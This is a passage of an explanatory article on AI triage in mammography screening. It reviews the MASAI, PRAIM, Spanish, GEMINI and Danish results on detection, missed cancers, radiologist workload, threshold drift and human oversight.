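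or 30 clinicians reading 30 diseased images each, plus healthy images for comparison. The calculation treats the readings as independent, so a design with separate groups would probably need more. One group should see only the uncertainty score and another the score with the uncertain region marked. A third group, with a region marked at random, would show whether any benefit came from the location or simply from having something to check.

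## Screening trials and deployed systems: workload and missed disease

Breast screening programmes already use software to decide how much human reading a mammogram gets. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every examination independently, although *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that over 99% of screening mammograms are cancer-free. Software might take over some of this reading. The screening trials are far larger than any of the experiments with heatmaps or uncertainty maps.

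### Suspicion and uncertainty

The commercial products rank examinations by how likely they are to show cancer. An obvious tumour gets a very high score even though there is little uncertainty about it. A deferral rule based on uncertainty could let the software report that case alone, but a screening programme sends it to more radiologists. When the likelihood of cancer is very low, uncertainty is usually low too, so the two kinds of score mostly agree.

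The products also mark regions, using detectors trained to find cancer. For the system in the German study described below, radiologists outlined findings on more than 200,000 images. The system in the Swedish trial scores each marked region from 1 to 98, and in one published example it scored a 5-millimetre cancer 84. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, shows a similar display, with an outlined cancer and a suspicion score. These scores estimate how suspicious a region looks, but they don't measure the stability of an explanation or the source of the model's uncertainty.

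The trials can show whether a screening programme can let software set the amount of human reading without missing more cancers. They also show how radiologists work when they know why a case was sent to them. They can't show whether an explanation-variability map or an uncertainty-attribution map would point to the right part of an image.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

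1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious regions, but the radiologists had instructions to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading.
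4. The radiologists were to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

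| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false positives barely changed. Interval cancers did not differ significantly between the groups. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20. That range corresponds to between about six fewer and three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. This is good evidence that the reduced reading did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but not proof that it prevented any.

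Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. They count a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer. The rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI (338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%) and 93 without (262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%). If the AI-supported group had found its 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. So about two thirds of the gain would have appeared without any fall in interval cancers.

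Some of the extra cancers may be tumours that the next screening round would have found, and finding those early could help. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. The details are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers had the lowest grade, so overdiagnosis could still explain part of the gain. The number of cancers found in the next round would help show whether it does.

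MASAI also can't show how much the region marks contributed, because the same women got the risk score, the triage and the marks together. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk score in the hope of making them more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. Radiologists who knew why they had been given a case did well in this trial. They didn't simply follow the software, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top risk group despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them.

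Practice with the system may also have improved detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that detection among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Combined with the final totals, these figures imply about 7 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system and came to trust it more. That wouldn't explain why detection fell in the group without AI, so chance probably also widened the gap.

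### PRAIM: a normal tag and a late warning

PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is closer to a deferral system. Its software, from the company Vara, makes a prediction only when it is confident, much as in the company's earlier simulation on stored mammograms. It sorts examinations into three groups:

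- It tagged 56.7% as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist.
- It left about 42% without a tag, and radiologists read these without help.
- It judged 1.5% highly suspicious. It said nothing about these at first, but if a radiologist reported the examination as normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist could change the report or keep it.

The warning appears after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, so it can't make them stop searching early. This timing is a sensible way to limit automation bias, and designers of uncertainty maps could copy it. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the warning appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be slightly too strong, because two radiologists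 read each examination and the other might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose radiologists rejected the warning had cancer.

The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of it. But the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between radiologists, and some radiologists in the comparison group had also seen the tag in the worklist. Even 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found after the warning, so the AI probably helped radiologists find more cancers overall.

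After adjustment, the main results were:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Of these, cancers confined to the milk ducts | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In PRAIM, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%. More than half of the increase came from cancers confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry than in MASAI. Results on interval cancers will take two to three years of follow-up.

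### When radiologists choose which cases get AI

In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, so women were not randomly assigned to groups. Some radiologists used it to read the normal-tagged examinations quickly, then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the new software's initial lack of a zoom function. But it shifted suspicious examinations into the comparison group, which would make AI look worse at finding cancer than it is.

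The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability $e$ that an examination would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by $1 - e$ and each one in the comparison group by $e$.

Suppose a group of radiologists reads 10,000 mammograms, and AI has no effect on what they find. The AI tags 6,000 of the examinations as normal, and none of these contain cancer. The other 4,000 contain 15 cancers per 1,000.

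| | Read with AI | Read without AI | Weights | Weighted total in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal tag | 4,800 | 1,200 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 960 |
| No normal tag | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 960 |

Without weights, the detection rate is 3.75 per 1,000 with AI (24 of 6,400) and 10 per 1,000 without it (36 of 3,600), so AI appears to cause most cancers to be missed. Weighting gives both groups the correct rate of 7.5 per 1,000.

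The weighting can balance only measured factors, so it would not correct for radiologists switching software after noticing something odd in an image. The researchers ran a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. This is encouraging, but the plausible range, from −9.9% to +11.6%, is so wide that a substantial bias remains possible.

The finding on recalls depends most on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 and the comparison group had 38.4; the adjustment reversed that difference. The AI group also had more examinations tagged normal, which should have lowered its recalls, so the reversal probably comes from differences between radiologists. I would trust the recall figures from MASAI more, because that trial assigned AI at random.

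### Hours of work for 1,000 examinations

Both studies express workload mainly as a number of readings, but readings differ in length. In PRAIM's AI group, the average reading took 39 seconds with a normal tag and 67 seconds without one. The median was 99 seconds for the most suspicious examinations. If 1,000 examinations include 567 with a normal tag, one radiologist needs

$$567 \times 39 + 433 \times 67 = 22{,}113 + 29{,}011 = 51{,}124 \text{ seconds,}$$

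or 14.2 hours. Leaving the normal-tagged ones unread removes 57% of the readings but only 43% of the time, because the remaining examinations take longer.

Reading is also only part of radiologists' work in screening. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimated the time spent on other tasks in Norway's programme. About 7.2% of examinations go to a consensus discussion, which they estimated takes 5 minutes and involves an average of 2.5 radiologists. These discussions lead to a recall for 3.2% of all examinations, and each recall takes one radiologist an hour. For every 1,000 examinations, radiologists therefore spend 15 hours on discussion and 32 hours on follow-up, which together exceed the 28.4 hours they spend on double reading.

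The table combines these Norwegian figures with the German reading times. The good case assumes that leaving examinations tagged as normal unread also cuts discussions by 19% and recalls by 15%, as PRAIM's researchers calculated for their own data. The bad case assumes that discussions stay the same, recalls rise by 15%, and radiologists spend 20% longer on each remaining examination because none is easy.

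| Radiologist hours per 1,000 examinations | Everything read twice | Normal-tagged unread, good case | Normal-tagged unread, bad case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 28.4 | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| Consensus discussions | 15.0 | 12.1 | 15.0 |
| Follow-up of recalled women | 32.0 | 27.2 | 36.8 |
| Total | 75.4 | 55.4 | 71.1 |

The same 57% cut in readings saves 27% of the hours in the good case and 6% in the bad one. A programme that wants to save time should watch its recall rate at least as closely as its number of readings.

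Hovda and colleagues similarly conclude that replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut reading from 9% to 4.5% of radiologists' work at Norway's breast centres, but that a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than this saves. They see the main benefit of AI as finding more cancers. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed EDITH, a new trial of AI-assisted screening, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

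### Leaving examinations unread

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. A Spanish trial, which enrolled women from March 2022 to January 2024, tested software that classed low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading. According to France's Institut national du cancer, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed both by standard double reading and by the AI strategy, in which two radiologists with AI support read only the examinations that were not low-risk. The AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women.

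The same women also had ordinary double reading, so the trial could count any cancers that radiologists found in the examinations the AI strategy left unread. Only follow-up can reveal the cancers that both strategies missed. Recalls also increased, even though all of the AI strategy's recalls came from the third of examinations that radiologists still read.

The choice of threshold can determine whether such a system misses disease. In the UK's GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, researchers used the study's data to model a workflow in which AI replaced the second reader for some examinations. One threshold cut workload by 44% but missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious threshold cut workload by 37% and missed none. The live workflow instead added an AI reading to the usual ones, which found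 more cancers but raised workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

Denmark has more experience with routine use. Its Capital Region introduced commercial software in November 2021 to choose between single and double reading and to mark lesions in higher-risk women, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and workload fell by 33.5%. The false-positive result is better than MASAI's, but the analysis was retrospective and not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

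Other imaging fields offer less evidence on deferral. *Augmentation or erosion?* names colonoscopy as the other area with strong evidence from randomised trials, but those trials don't test deferral because the software points out possible growths to a doctor who is already looking. Chest X-rays are a more natural candidate for leaving normal images unread by clinicians, but the share of abnormal images varies much more than in breast screening. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites figures from 1% to 20%.

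Suppose a classifier clears 60% of normal chest X-rays and wrongly clears 5% of abnormal ones. The results for 1,000 X-rays would be:

| Abnormal X-rays | Sent to a radiologist | Cleared | Abnormal among the cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 405.5 | 594.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 510 | 490 | 10 |

At the second hospital, a cleared X-ray is 24 times as likely to be abnormal, although the classifier works equally well at both. A trial in a population with few abnormal images can't show that the same threshold is safe in a hospital ward.

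### When the deferral rate drifts

In the table, the share of X-rays sent to a radiologist rises only from 41% to 51% between those hospitals, while the number of missed abnormalities rises twentyfold. A hospital that monitors only its deferral rate could therefore underestimate how much has changed.

The rate is still worth tracking because it is available immediately and changes readily. Developers often choose thresholds to produce a certain workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of how programmes integrate AI, describes a simulation in which researchers set the lower threshold to exclude about half of all examinations, and another to produce as many consensus discussions as two radiologists would. A threshold chosen this way produces the intended workload only while new images get similar scores to the old ones.

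In the trials, the software put fewer examinations in some groups than intended. MASAI's software was meant to put about a tenth of examinations in the highest group but put 7.2% there. Vara set its thresholds to tag 60% as normal, but the software tagged 56.7%. Neither gap seems to have done harm, but with so many women, chance doesn't explain them. PRAIM also covered mammography machines from five manufacturers, and the company updated its AI models three times during the study. The overall figure can't show whether a particular machine or update affected the rate.

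Small changes in the scores can have large effects near a threshold. If scores follow a bell curve and the top 10% get a second reader, a new scanner that raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations increases that share to 16%. One that lowers them by the same amount reduces it to 6%, and some women who should have had two readers would get one. A site with 1,000 examinations a week would notice quickly, because with a true rate of $p = 0.10$ the weekly rate normally stays within about

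$$p \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.10 \pm 0.019,$$

or between 8.1% and 11.9%.

Checking for missed cancers is much slower. A programme that stops reading normal-tagged mammograms could ask radiologists to read a random sample of them. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 such examinations, or about one in 5,800. At that rate, a sample would need roughly 58,000 examinations to include ten cancers that radiologists could find, and a change in the software's miss rate would be hard to detect with a smaller sample. Interval cancers are a better measure of harm, but they take years to appear, and by then the software may have been updated several times.

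The company behind the software used in PRAIM monitored its predictions live, as rules for medical devices already on the market require. This monitoring can detect a sudden jump in the share of exams tagged normal after a scanner is replaced, but it can't detect a cancer in an exam that the software tags as normal and nobody reads.

### Human oversight

European guidelines recommend double reading, and Hovda and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring that people oversee AI decisions in health care. They therefore consider replacing one of the two radiologists with AI to be the largest reduction in reading that Europe currently allows. They note that "overseen" still needs to be defined, and that a definition might allow software to read low-risk mammograms alone. PRAIM's researchers want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading can replace double reading, after an assessment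 of the risks, benefits and legal implications.

Oversight could mean that a radiologist looks at every image, or that a screening programme checks the software's results and can change its threshold or switch it off. PRAIM gives an idea of the workload and false alarms involved in the first approach. Counting one reading per examination, radiologists in the AI group spent about 1,680 hours on normal-tagged mammograms and found 20 cancers, or one every 84 hours. On the other examinations, they found one about every 70 minutes. They also recalled 1,905 women with normal-tagged mammograms, so about 94 women had a false alarm for each cancer found.

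Radiologists might prevent more harm by spending those hours on the untagged examinations. But the 20 women whose cancers the software tagged as normal would probably disagree, and a programme that stops reading normal-tagged mammograms should say openly that it accepts some missed cancers in exchange. Requiring a human to read every image doesn't remove this trade-off. The median reading of a normal-tagged mammogram took 16 seconds, and a radiologist who expects to find nothing can meet the requirement without checking carefully.
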